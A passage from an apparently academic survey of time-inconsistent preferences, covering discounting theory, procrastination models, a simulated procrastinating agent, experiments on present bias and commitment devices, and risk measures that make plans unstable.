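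In Strotz's continuous-time model, the consumer's best plan spreads the stock so that a little extra consumption would add the same discounted utility on every date. Planned consumption therefore falls quickly where the discount weights fall quickly. The weights depend on how far each date is from the present, so they shift as time passes. When the consumer reconsiders later, he chooses the same plan only if the weights over the remaining dates fall at the same proportional rate as before. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

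Only the part of the weight that depends on distance from the present has to be geometric, so the consumer can value champagne more on his birthday and still be consistent.

### The general condition

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the agent to hold any list of weights on any date. In the notation used earlier, $d^k_t$ is the weight that the agent gives at date $k$ to a reward at date $t$. They prove that the weights are time-consistent if and only if for every date $k$ there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

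$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

In words, the weights at each later date must be a rescaling of the original weights for the dates that remain.

One direction follows from the definition of value. If the condition holds, then at any history the agent can reach by date $k$,

$$V^{\pi}_{d^k}(h_{<k}) = \sum_{i \ge k} R^{\pi}(h_{<k})_i\, \alpha_k d^1_i = \alpha_k V^{\pi}_{d^1}(h_{<k})$$

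The value of every policy has been multiplied by the same positive number, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. The same is true at all later histories.

Conversely, suppose that the weights at date $k$ are not a rescaling of the original ones. Then the relative weight of some two dates $t_1 < t_2$, both at or after $k$, has changed. For example, suppose $t_2$ originally counted 0.97 times as much as $t_1$ but at date $k$ counts only 0.5 times as much. If the agent must choose at date $k$ between a reward of 0.73 at $t_1$ and a reward of 1 at $t_2$, it should wait according to the original weights, because 0.97 is more than 0.73, but take the earlier reward according to its present weights, because 0.5 is less than 0.73. Whatever the two ratios are, setting the first reward halfway between them produces a reversal, so there is always an environment in which the agent abandons its plan.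 The choice between 100 and 110 dollars reverses for the same reason, since 100/110 is about 0.91, which lies between 31/32 and 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter treat weights of zero separately. If an agent's weight on a date falls to zero, the agent becomes indifferent between a reward on that date and no reward, although it used to prefer the reward.

### Lifetimes, windows and age

The theorem implies that an agent discounts consistently if it assigns one weight to each calendar time step and uses those same weights whenever it plans. The weights can follow any pattern. An agent with a *fixed lifetime* gives a weight of 1 to every step up to some final step and 0 to every step after it. As it ages, it drops the steps that have passed and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The drawback is that its designer has to know the lifetime in advance.

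An agent with a *moving window* gives a weight of 1 to the present step and a fixed number of steps after it, and 0 to the rest. At any single step, its weights look like those of an agent with a fixed lifetime. But if the window is two steps long, the agent gives step 3 a weight of 0 when it is at step 1 and a weight of 1 when it reaches step 2. The agent is inconsistent because no rescaling can turn 0 into 1.

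The same contrast arises with smoother weights. *Power discounting* gives a reward at step t a weight of $t^{-\beta}$, with β above 1 and t counted from the agent's first step. The curve resembles a hyperbolic one, but a hyperbolic curve restarts from the present at every step. Power discounting is consistent because each reward's weight stays fixed as time passes. The agent also looks further ahead as it ages. With β = 2, about half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps, so the agent looks roughly 10 steps ahead at step 10 and roughly 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000.

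Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons for letting discount weights change with age. First, children plan a few months ahead while adults think about retirement, and a model of people should allow for the difference. Second, an agent that is learning about its environment can benefit from becoming more patient. A Bayesian agent that discounts geometrically will try unfamiliar slot machines only up to a point, because the knowledge would be useful too late to matter to it, and it may then play an inferior machine forever. But growing patience is consistent only if the young agent already weighs distant dates against each other as its older self will. An agent that uses power discounting does this, since even at step 1 it gives nearly equal weight to steps 1,000 and 1,001. A child who gives retirement no weight and later saves for it does not meet this condition.

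Hyperbolic weights on a single day therefore don't show that an agent is inconsistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes an agent that discounts rewards because they may become unavailable. The agent believes this risk is constant but doesn't know how large it is. If the risk is λ, the chance that a reward is still available after t days is $e^{-\lambda t}$. When the agent's beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution, averaging this chance over those beliefs gives a hyperbolic function of t, which in the simplest case is 1/(1 + t).

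An agent like this, offered the two payments, also plans to wait for the 110 dollars. By day 30, the offer has survived for a month, so the agent has concluded that the risk is probably small. It now puts the chance of the offer surviving another day at 31/32, which makes the larger payment worth 106.6 dollars, and it waits as planned. Its weights on day 30 are the original ones multiplied by 31. The person at the start of this section has the same weights on day 0, but a month later she discounts as if she had learned nothing about the risk.

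If weights are consistent but not geometric, the agent must take the date into account when it acts, because the best action in the same situation can differ between step 10 and step 1,000. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues proposed a method for approximating hyperbolic discounting. Schultheis and colleagues criticise it because its policy ignores the date. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a time-consistent method whose policy can change over time reaches high rewards sooner than the 2019 method.

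### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Three properties are easy to confuse here, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates them. Each requires a person to answer two questions about payments in the same way. There are three questions in all:

- A: On day 0, do you prefer 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31?
- B: On day 0, do you prefer 100 on day 0 or 110 on day 1?
- C: On day 30, do you prefer 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31?

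*Stationarity* requires the same answer to A and B, so on any one day, moving both payments equally far into the future does not change the choice. *Time invariance* requires the same answer to B and C, so a choice between money now and money tomorrow is the same on every day. *Time consistency* requires the same answer to A and C, which have the same payments on the same dates and differ only in the day on which the person chooses.

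Any two of the properties imply the third. If A and B have the same answer, and B and C have the same answer, then A and C do too. The other two combinations work the same way. Halevy's general proof applies this argument to all amounts and dates. The following ways of weighting a reward on day t, judged on day k, show that no single property implies another.

| Weight | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
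|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma^{t-k}$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $1/(1+t-k)$ | no | yes | no |
| $1/(1+t)$ | no | no | yes |
| $\gamma_k^{\,t-k}$, with a new $\gamma_k$ each day | yes | no | no |

The last row describes someone who discounts geometrically every day but at a rate that varies with mood. An agent can also lack all three properties. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) studies such an agent, which is using up a resource and discounts hyperbolically with a κ that fluctuates over time.

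According to Halevy, most earlier work assumed time invariance. Under that assumption, a person is consistent exactly when her preferences are stationary, so an experimenter can ask questions A and B in one session and infer the answer to C. Without the assumption, someone who answers A and B differently may still keep to every plan. Koopmans, who introduced stationarity in 1960, had warned that stationarity concerns only the preferences that guide present decisions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further, finding some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

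The distinction matters for groups. Suppose two people discount geometrically, with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, and a planner maximises the average of their discounted utilities. On day 0, the planner values day 2 at (0.81 + 0.25)/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.76, relative to day 1. On day 1, if the planner again gives the two people equal weight, that value falls to (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 0.7. The planner is therefore inconsistent, even though each person is consistent. Some economists have concluded that any group that gives weight to more than one member's time preferences must be inconsistent.

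Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that this conclusion depends on time invariance. The planner can stay consistent by multiplying each person's weight by that person's γ every day. On day 1 the patient person has 64% of the weight, and the planner still values day 2 at about 0.76. After ten days the patient person has 99.7% of the weight, which the impatient one may find hard to accept. Millner and Heal reply that changing the weights this way is equivalent to giving the two people fixed weights and counting their utility over their whole lives. They think this is often the better standard for decisions within a group.

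### How much an agent can lose

The agent that looked only one step ahead kept waiting for a larger reward and received nothing. A longer window does not help. With a window of 1,000 steps, the agent plans at the start to collect a reward of more than 0.999, but it still waits forever.

Small inconsistencies do much less damage. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss by *regret*: the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent gets by replanning at every step, both judged by the weights of the first date. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

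$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \Delta_{k,k+1}$$

$\Delta_{k,k+1}$ measures how much the weights change between date $k$ and date $k+1$. It is the sum, over the remaining dates, of the absolute differences between the two lists of weights. The step $t$ is the first from which no policy can expect more than ε of further value under the original weights. For ε above 0, such a step exists because the 2013 paper requires the remaining value to shrink at a common rate for all policies. This requirement also repairs the 2011 existence theorem.

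Suppose rounding errors change the weights by a total of 0.001 per step, and at most 0.01 of value remains from step 51 on. The regret is then at most 0.01 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.06. The bound is useful only if the two lists are on the same scale. For example, a geometric discounter that resets the weight of the present to 1 every day is perfectly consistent, even though its weights change a great deal.

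The bound also shows when a limited search depth is harmless. An agent with summable, consistent weights may be able to compute only N steps ahead, which gives it a moving window. Each step adds one new date to the window, and the added regret is at most that date's weight. If the weights halve at every step and the agent looks 10 steps ahead, its total regret is below 0.002, where the total value of the future is at most 1. If the agent doesn't discount within the window, every new date has a weight of 1, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

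Lattimore and Hutter also show that no much smaller bound holds in general. They construct an agent that gives no weight to the present step and full weight to each later step up to a deadline. At every step, the agent can start collecting a steady reward of nearly 1 per step, or wait one more step for a slightly better one. Waiting gives up only the present step's reward, which has no weight, so the agent always waits. If the deadline allows for ten rewards, the agent initially expects to collect almost 10 but ends up with nothing of value under its initial weights. Its regret is therefore almost 10, and the bound is only slightly above 10.

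### Tasks that become more expensive

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, study the same kind of loss in tasks with a definite goal. They represent a task as a graph in which points are stages of progress and arrows are actions, each with a cost. The agent wants to reach the goal at low cost, but its *present bias* makes it count the cost of the next action in full and multiply all later costs by a fraction β. It is also *naive*, meaning that it wrongly expects to keep to its plan.

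In their first example, β is 1/2 and three routes lead to the goal, each with three actions. The first route's actions cost 16, 2 and 2, and the second's cost 8, 8 and 8. The third starts with the same action as the second, followed by actions that cost 2 and 16. At the start, the routes' discounted costs are 18, 16 and 17, so the agent sets out on the second. After the first action, continuing has a discounted cost of 8 + 4 = 12 and switching to the third route has one of 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent switches. Its total undiscounted cost is 26, compared with 20 for the first route and 24 for the second.

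An agent can also incur costs on a task and then abandon it. Suppose a student has three weeks to complete two small projects. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and finishing the course is worth 16. With β = 1/2, she takes the first week off and plans to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week, doing one project now and one later would cost 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both for the third week would cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she leaves them. In the third week, she compares a cost of 9 with a discounted reward of 8 and drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she completes both. Removing an option therefore makes her better off, and Kleinberg and Oren point out that this can never happen to a time-consistent agent.

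The worst cases resemble a story by the economist George Akerlof, who had to post a parcel and kept putting it off until the next day. Suppose that posting it takes 10 units of effort and each day of delay is as bad as 1 more unit. If present burdens feel twice as large as future ones, posting today feels like 20 units and posting tomorrow feels like 11 or 12. He therefore waits every day until a deadline forces him to act. After 30 days, the total burden is 40 units instead of 10.

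If the job gets harder with delay, the loss can grow exponentially. Suppose finishing costs 1 today, the cost rises by half with each postponement, and waiting is free. With β = 1/2, finishing tomorrow always seems to cost three-quarters as much as finishing now, so the agent keeps postponing. After 20 postponements, the job costs about 3,325 instead of 1. The agent keeps postponing whenever the cost grows by a factor smaller than 1/β at each step.

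Kleinberg and Oren prove that exponential losses require this kind of structure. An agent with β = 1/2 will never take an action that more than doubles the true cost of reaching the goal, because even half the remaining cost would then exceed the full cost of the best route available now. To incur a very large loss, the agent therefore has to pass through many stages at which the remaining cost rises, each with its own lower-cost route to the goal. The agent's path and the routes it passes up form a "fan", a chain of points that all connect to one hub, as in Akerlof's story. For any exponential rate of loss, a large enough graph with losses at that rate must contain a fan whose size is at least a fixed share of the graph's, though some points of the fan may each correspond to several connected points of the graph.

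The model assumes a constant degree of bias. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes later work in which the bias varies at random from step to step. The worst-case ratio between the agent's cost and the lowest possible cost can be exponential or stay below a constant, depending on how the bias varies.

### A procrastinating program

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several kinds of discounting by comparing each action of a simulated agent with what it had planned one step earlier. They ran the simulations in AIXIjs, a web-based platform for experiments with simple agents. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move one step along a path that paid 1,000 on the sixth consecutive move. Taking the small reward sent it back to the start of the path. Over 200 steps, an agent that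 always went for the large reward collected 33,000, and one that always took the small reward collected 792.

In experiments with geometric discounting, with γ from 0.1 to 1, the agent showed no inconsistent actions. It always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and went for the large one when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, probably because they were nearly equal in value and its search was only approximate.

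With hyperbolic discounting, of the κ values tested from 1 to 3, only 1.8 produced inconsistency, and at that value all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then make the six moves to the large one. It never left the small reward, and it finished with 792. An observer who saw only its actions could not have told it apart from an agent with no interest in the large reward.

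The agent with power discounting took small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated between small and large rewards, and finally went only for the large one. It collected a total reward of 15,412 and took no inconsistent actions. Its behavior changed more than any other agent's, but a consistent agent can become more far-sighted without departing from a plan.

The parameter values are less reliable than the patterns. A larger κ should make an agent more impatient, yet the experimenters report short-sighted behavior below 1.8 and far-sighted behavior above it. By their formula, when κ = 1.8, setting out at once is worth 100 and taking one more small reward first is worth about 89, so the agent should not procrastinate. The agent with power discounting should have gone for the large reward from the first step, when it was worth about 164. Either the approximate search or the way the software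 computed the weights must have made the agents behave differently from the formulas. The formula with κ does produce procrastination when κ is larger. With κ = 10, setting out at once is worth 19.6 and taking one more small reward first is worth 20.4. An agent that looks ten steps ahead will make the same comparison at the next step.

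## Evidence that people reverse their plans

Lamont and colleagues could read their program's plan at every step and compare it with what the program did next. Experimenters who study animals and people have to infer plans from choices. Most early studies did this by varying how far in advance subjects chose between the same two rewards.

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons two keys to peck. One key brought 2 seconds of access to food after a delay, and the other brought 4 seconds of access, but 4 seconds later. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird chose, so taking the earlier reward did not make the next trial start sooner. When the smaller reward came almost at once, all six birds preferred it. The experimenters then varied the delay before the smaller reward up to 12 seconds, keeping the 4-second gap between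 the rewards. By the time the delay reached 8 seconds, every bird had switched to the larger reward, a reversal that geometric discounting cannot produce.

The experiment took 11 months, and at the end the birds faced the shortest delay again. Four went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one. Those two had earlier chosen the smaller reward at the same delays, so their preferences had changed with experience.

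The pigeons in this experiment could not reverse their choices, because both keys went dark after the first peck. Earlier, in 1972, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green came closer to testing plans. Their pigeons took the smaller reward when it was available immediately, but chose the larger one when they could commit to it in advance.

### Asking people once

In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. Typical answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the implied yearly discount rates as 277%, 139% and 63%. Someone who discounts geometrically and wants $30 after three months would want $240 after a year, because the amount would double every three months.

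In 1994, Leonard Green, Nathanael Fristoe and Joel Myerson had people choose between pairs of rewards, as Ainslie and Herrnstein had done with pigeons. One choice was between $20 now and $50 in three months, and another added a week to both delays. As the delays grew, people tended to switch from the smaller reward to the larger one. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995) reports that 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger reward to the smaller as both came closer.

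These studies of people show only that preferences depend on delay, although Thaler called his paper evidence of "dynamic inconsistency". Someone with such preferences may still keep to every plan if her preferences are not time-invariant, so a test for inconsistency has to ask her again when the earlier payment falls due. The 1995 paper concludes only that stationarity fails.

In the experiments that Halevy reviews, between 17% and 54% of people become more patient when both payments move further into the future, but these figures don't measure how many of them would break a plan.

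### Asking the same people again

Halevy put that question to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He used their weekly tutorials so that collecting a later payment required no extra trip. In week 0, each student chose between $100 at once and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. Each also chose between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five weeks. In week 4, the students chose again between $100 at once and more money a week later. The amount at which a student began to prefer waiting shows the price she put on a week's delay.

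A coin toss decided whether the choices from week 0 or week 4 counted for the later payments, and students could not see their old answers. A few students, drawn by lot, received payments on this scale, and the rest received them on a scale of $10. Because a student might give matching answers just to hedge against the coin toss, Halevy ran a second version with a five-week gap. These students did not know they would choose again, and only their new choices counted for the later payments.

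The table sorts students by whether the three prices were equal. "Near" is the week 0 price of a wait starting that day, "planned" is the week 0 price of the later wait, and "actual" is the price of the later wait when its start date arrived.

| Prices of a week's delay | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 41 | 22 |
| Planned and actual equal, near different | 15 | 3 |
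| Near and actual equal, planned different | 12 | 6 |
| Near and planned equal, actual different | 25 | 12 |
| All three different | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

The students in the first two rows were time-consistent. They make up 48% of the students in the first version and 42% in the second. If a one-dollar difference counts as zero, the shares rise to 60% and 56%.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts the third row, where the planned price is below the other two. Only 3 students in the first version and 5 in the second fitted that pattern exactly. Judging from a single session would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students in the first version. Of these, 25 gave answers in week 0 that looked steady but later changed them, and 15 gave answers that looked unsteady but kept to them.

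In the first version, students wanted an average of $3.68 extra to wait a week from week 0. They said in week 0 that they would want $4.21 to wait a week from week 4, but when week 4 came they wanted $4.92. Their answers in week 0 therefore showed no sign of present bias, yet they became somewhat more impatient than they had planned. The difference between $4.21 and $4.92 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

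### Other reasons for changing one's mind

A later payment, unlike one already in the student's hand, depends on the experimenter's honesty and on the student turning up. This risk can explain the 15 students whose near and planned prices differed but who kept to their plans. Halevy suggests that some did not trust the experimenter at first but expected that they would if the money was still on offer in week 4. Others may have expected to miss more tutorials towards the end of term. Neither group would have a reason to change its plans if events matched its expectations.

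A shortage of cash can also make a student impatient. In the first version, 25 students turned down every later amount, even $110, in at least one of the two choices that offered $100 immediately. They include 18 of the 37 students who became more impatient than planned. Excluding these 25 students raises the share who are time-consistent from 48% to 55%. With the one-dollar tolerance, the share without them is 68%.

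Easy credit distorts the results in the opposite direction. Someone who can borrow $100 cheaply should choose $110 next week over $100 today, however impatient she is, because she can spend borrowed money now and repay it from the larger payment. Her choice then reflects her bank's interest rate and is weak evidence of how she weighs enjoyment now against enjoyment later.

Even a reversal that most people make in the same direction may come from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a woman has to order either cake or an apple on Monday for Friday's lunch. There is an 80% chance that on Friday she will prefer the cake by 1 point, and a 20% chance that she will have an upset stomach and prefer the apple by 10 points. On Monday she should order the apple, because its expected advantage is 2 points, against 0.8 for the cake. If a hundred such people could change their orders on Friday, about eighty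 would switch from apple to cake, and all would be time-consistent. They had planned all along to eat cake if they felt well and the apple if they didn't, but on Monday they could order only one.

People may also misjudge their circumstances. Someone who expects every coming week to be quieter than the present one will keep postponing work, even if she gives today and next week the same weight. More information about how she spends her time could correct her expectations, but it would not change how a present-biased person weighs today against next week.

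Some reversals are probably noise. Few people know to the dollar what they would charge to wait a week, and rough answers will differ from one month to the next. These errors should raise the price about as often as they lower it. In Halevy's first version, 37 of the 61 time-inconsistent students became more impatient than planned and 24 became more patient. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than one time in ten.

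### Choices about work

Tedious work, unlike money, cannot be saved or borrowed, so people bear the effort when they do it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, therefore compared choices about effort with choices about money. Over seven weeks, about a hundred Berkeley students divided dull tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two working days, once in advance and again when the first day arrived. They assigned about 9% more work to the first day in advance than they did once it came. Their choices about money showed very little inconsistency.

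Halevy doubts that the difference between money and effort caused this result. The students made their advance choices in the laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. A random draw also decided which choice would count, and earlier and later choices had unequal chances of being drawn. People's reactions to those chances might look like inconsistency. In a replication with equal chances, planned and later allocations differed significantly only at some of the rates at which students could trade earlier tasks for later ones.

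Random draws may also hide present bias. If a choice made on the working day has only some chance of taking effect, its consequence is immediate but uncertain. In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again just before work began. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. Many earlier experiments on effort used random draws, so they may have underestimated present bias. The result makes it harder to separate a preference for the present from a preference for certainty.

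### How strong present bias is

Most researchers express present bias as the β of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where β = 1 means no bias. With the payments of 100 and 110 dollars and no other discounting, a person reverses her choice only if β is below 100/110, or about 0.91.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. A β below 1 indicates present bias, meaning that people give extra weight to the present. In each experiment, people divided a budget of money or work between two dates at various rates of exchange. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers report results showing present bias more readily than other results, which would make the average β too low.

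Imai and colleagues tried several corrections for this in their 2019 working paper, and the conclusion for effort depends on which correction is right. Two methods put β for effort at 0.90 and 0.93, but a third puts it at 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Only 24 of the estimates, from nine studies, concern effort, which is too few to settle the question. For money, all three methods give values close to 1.

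A broader analysis gives less support to the view that people have almost no present bias about money. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies, including some that used other methods. Its estimate of β for money is closer to 1 than the 0.87 reported in an earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021).

| Estimate of β | Money | Effort or other non-monetary rewards |
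|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, average allowing for differences between studies | 0.976 | 0.880 |
| Imai and colleagues, corrected for selective reporting | 0.987 to 1.000 | 0.904 to 0.993 |
| Cheung and colleagues (2025) | 0.938 | 0.750 |

In *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Cheung and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for the present-bias parameter of 0.905 to 0.972 for money and 0.643 to 0.857 for non-monetary rewards. They found no sign of selective reporting in the non-monetary estimates. Present bias is weaker for effort than for other non-monetary rewards, such as real consumption. This helps to explain why their non-monetary estimate is much lower than that of Imai and colleagues, whose non-monetary studies all concern effort.

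With a β of 0.938, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth about 103 today, so the average person offered 100 dollars today would wait as planned. With a β of 0.75, a delayed reward of 110 is worth only 82.5, so the average person would take an immediate reward of 100 instead. Imai and colleagues found more present bias when people received "immediate" payments by the end of the session than when they were promised them by the end of the day.

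We can infer little about any one person from an average β, since a few strongly biased people among many unbiased ones could produce the same average as a slight bias in everyone. Many estimates also come from a single session, so they measure how preferences depend on delay, not whether people break their plans. The best evidence of reversals comes from studies that track people's effort over time. These studies indicate that people on average do less unpleasant work on the day than they had planned, but it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from discounting and how much from optimism or changed circumstances.

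### Who wants to be bound

Demand for commitment can help separate these explanations. The woman who may have an upset stomach on Friday would not pay to make Monday's order final, because a final order for the apple is worth 2 points to her, while the freedom to choose on Friday is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. But someone who expects to be tempted on Friday to act against her present judgement may have good reason to give up that freedom.

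Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to test whether people would choose to restrict access to their own savings. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, asking hypothetical questions about sooner and later rewards. A month later they offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account with such restrictions, and 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were significantly more likely to open an account.

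After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among the clients offered the account than in the control group. This comparison includes clients who declined the offer, so the difference is not just due to thriftier clients choosing the account. It is less certain why clients accepted, because a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for money, and a perfectly time-consistent person might want one for that reason.

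Relatives are less likely to explain the results of an experiment with data-entry workers in India. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan offered the workers a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target and paid nothing extra if they met it. Halevy puts the take-up at 35%. The workers produced more when they had this choice, and they worked harder as payday approached. Take-up was lower, at 11%, when Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed to quit.

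Commitment does not always help the people who choose it. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found robust demand among students for self-imposed deadlines, but the deadlines did not raise the share of tasks they completed. Students put off the work until shortly before the deadline and then found it took longer than they had expected. In another Philippine experiment, Anett John let savers choose their own penalty for missing regular deposits. Savings rose on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to change their behavior.

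Some people accept a commitment without any clear wish to be bound. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts with penalties for exercising too little, and others with penalties for exercising too much. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. Acceptance was only weakly related to other measures of time inconsistency, although the contracts to exercise more did increase attendance. Accepting a single commitment is therefore weak evidence of time inconsistency, and refusing one is weak evidence of consistency, because a naive person sees no need for a penalty.

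## Attitudes to risk that make plans unstable

An agent can abandon its plans even if it doesn't discount, never changes its tastes and updates its beliefs correctly. This can happen if, given its attitude to risk, the whole plan gets worse when one branch improves and the others stay the same. Such an attitude violates the premise that the improvement raises the plan's value.

### A plan to throw money away

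Suppose an agent scores every prospect by its mean minus its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A fair coin will be tossed. On tails the agent gets 0. On heads it gets 2, which it can then keep or cut to 1.

Before the toss, keeping has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 0. Cutting has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.25, and the agent plans to throw away half its winnings. Once heads has come up, no uncertainty is left, so keeping scores 2 and cutting scores 1, and the agent keeps the money.

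If the agent fills in an action tree, it marks "keep" and values the toss at 0, whereas the best policy is worth 0.25. Suppose the agent can choose between the toss and a sure payment of 0.1. An agent that replans at every step turns down the payment because it intends to cut its winnings, but then it keeps them. Judged before the toss, keeping the winnings is worth 0, so the agent would have done better to take the payment.

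If heads brings x and tails brings c, the score is (x + c)/2 − (x − c)²/4, which is highest when x is c + 1. With 1 on tails instead of 0, the agent would plan to keep the 2, by 1.25 to 1. Its plan for heads therefore depends on what it would have received on tails. More generally, the score of a plan is

$$\text{average score of the branches} \;-\; \text{variance of the branches' means}$$

When the agent reaches a branch, it considers only that branch's own score, so the last term disappears. *Naïve Markowitz Policies* (2022) traces the inconsistency to the same property of variance. It finds that, in a standard stock market model, an investor who keeps reoptimising always takes more risk than one who foresees his later choices.

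An agent that kept to its plan would look like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. With a utility of 2x − x², which is highest at 1, an agent would choose to cut the 2 to 1 both before and after the toss. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) describes a similar equivalence for investors who weigh average returns against the worst outcomes. But the matching utility depends on the problem, and in the coin example it would be 4x − x² if tails brought 1.

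### The worst tenth of outcomes

Variance is an unusual measure of risk because it can make an agent refuse free money. Plans can also be unstable under measures without this defect, such as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which at a level of 10% is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent takes a path that yields a reward of 2 with probability 90% and otherwise leads to a bad state. In that state, the agent can choose either a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%.

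| Choice in the bad state | CVaR at the start | CVaR in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0 for certain | 0 | **0** |
| Gamble | **0.7** | −2 |

At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the agent reaches the bad state, so the agent averages everything that can happen there, and the gamble looks good. Once in the bad state, the agent considers only the worst 10% of what can still happen, which was the worst 1% at the start, so it abandons the gamble it had planned.

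The agent could keep to its plan by raising its level from 10% to 100% when it reaches the bad state, which would make it indifferent to risk there. Its tolerance for risk would then depend on how unlucky it had been.

Using the same risk measure at every decision point is time-inconsistent, as *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) shows, although it calls the approach "eminently sensible". In an example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021), the seller of a stock option uses CVaR to plan how to protect herself against losses over two periods. When she applies the same measure again after one period, she departs from the plan. Her original calculation understated the capital she needed by 6%.

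### Outcomes that don't count

Some agents care only about outcomes in which they survive. Nutz and Zhang (2019), in *Conditional Optimal Stopping*, study when such an agent should stop and collect a payoff. Their example can be read as a story about a firm. If the firm stops at once, it gets 2. If it waits one period, it gets good or bad news with equal probability, and stopping then brings 10 after good news or 3 after bad news. If it continues after good news, it gets 3 on average. If it continues after bad news, it has an even chance of surviving with 2 or going bankrupt.

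The firm ignores bankruptcy and averages its payoff over the remaining cases. If it stops after either kind of news, the average is 6.5. If it stops after good news and continues after bad, the average is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac14 \times 2}{\tfrac34} = 7\tfrac13$$

The firm therefore plans to continue after bad news, even though continuing yields at most 2 and stopping yields 3. Bankruptcy removes half of the unlucky cases from the average, which raises the share of lucky cases from one half to two thirds. Once the bad news arrives, the lucky cases are no longer possible, so the firm compares 3 with 2 and stops. If it foresees this, the best it can expect at the start is 6.5.

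### Planning in a casino

*Rank-dependent* preferences give an outcome a weight that depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other outcomes. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, combines such weights with a separate treatment of gains and losses. For gains, a person replaces the probability P of doing at least this well with

$$w(P) = \frac{P^{\delta}}{\bigl(P^{\delta} + (1-P)^{\delta}\bigr)^{1/\delta}}$$

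The median subject had a δ of 0.65. At this value, a probability of 0.1% is weighted as if it were about 1.1%, which can explain why people buy lottery tickets. The person knows the true odds, so the weights express a taste for long shots.

Suppose a casino offers a gambler up to five even bets of $1. If he wins the first four, he can leave with $4 or bet again and end up with $5 or $3. He has at least $3 either way, so he compares an extra dollar for certain with an even chance of two extra dollars. He treats an even chance as about 44%, so the bet is worth 88 cents to him, less than the certain dollar, and he leaves.

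When he enters the casino, he judges the same decision differently. Four wins in a row have a probability of 1/16, which counts as 13.8%, and five have a probability of 1/32, which counts as 9.3%. Planning to leave after four wins is worth 13.8 cents, and planning to bet again is worth 18.6 cents, so he plans to bet again. Here each extra dollar is equally valuable, but the reversal remains if the value of extra gains declines as Tversky and Kahneman estimated.

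Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, applies the theory to a whole casino visit. For a wide range of parameters, the gambler's best plan is to continue while he is winning and leave if he starts to lose, which limits his losses and preserves a small chance of a large gain. Once he is playing, he wants to leave when he is winning and continue when he is losing. A gambler who foresees this stays out of the casino unless he can commit to his plan, for example by leaving his bank card at home.

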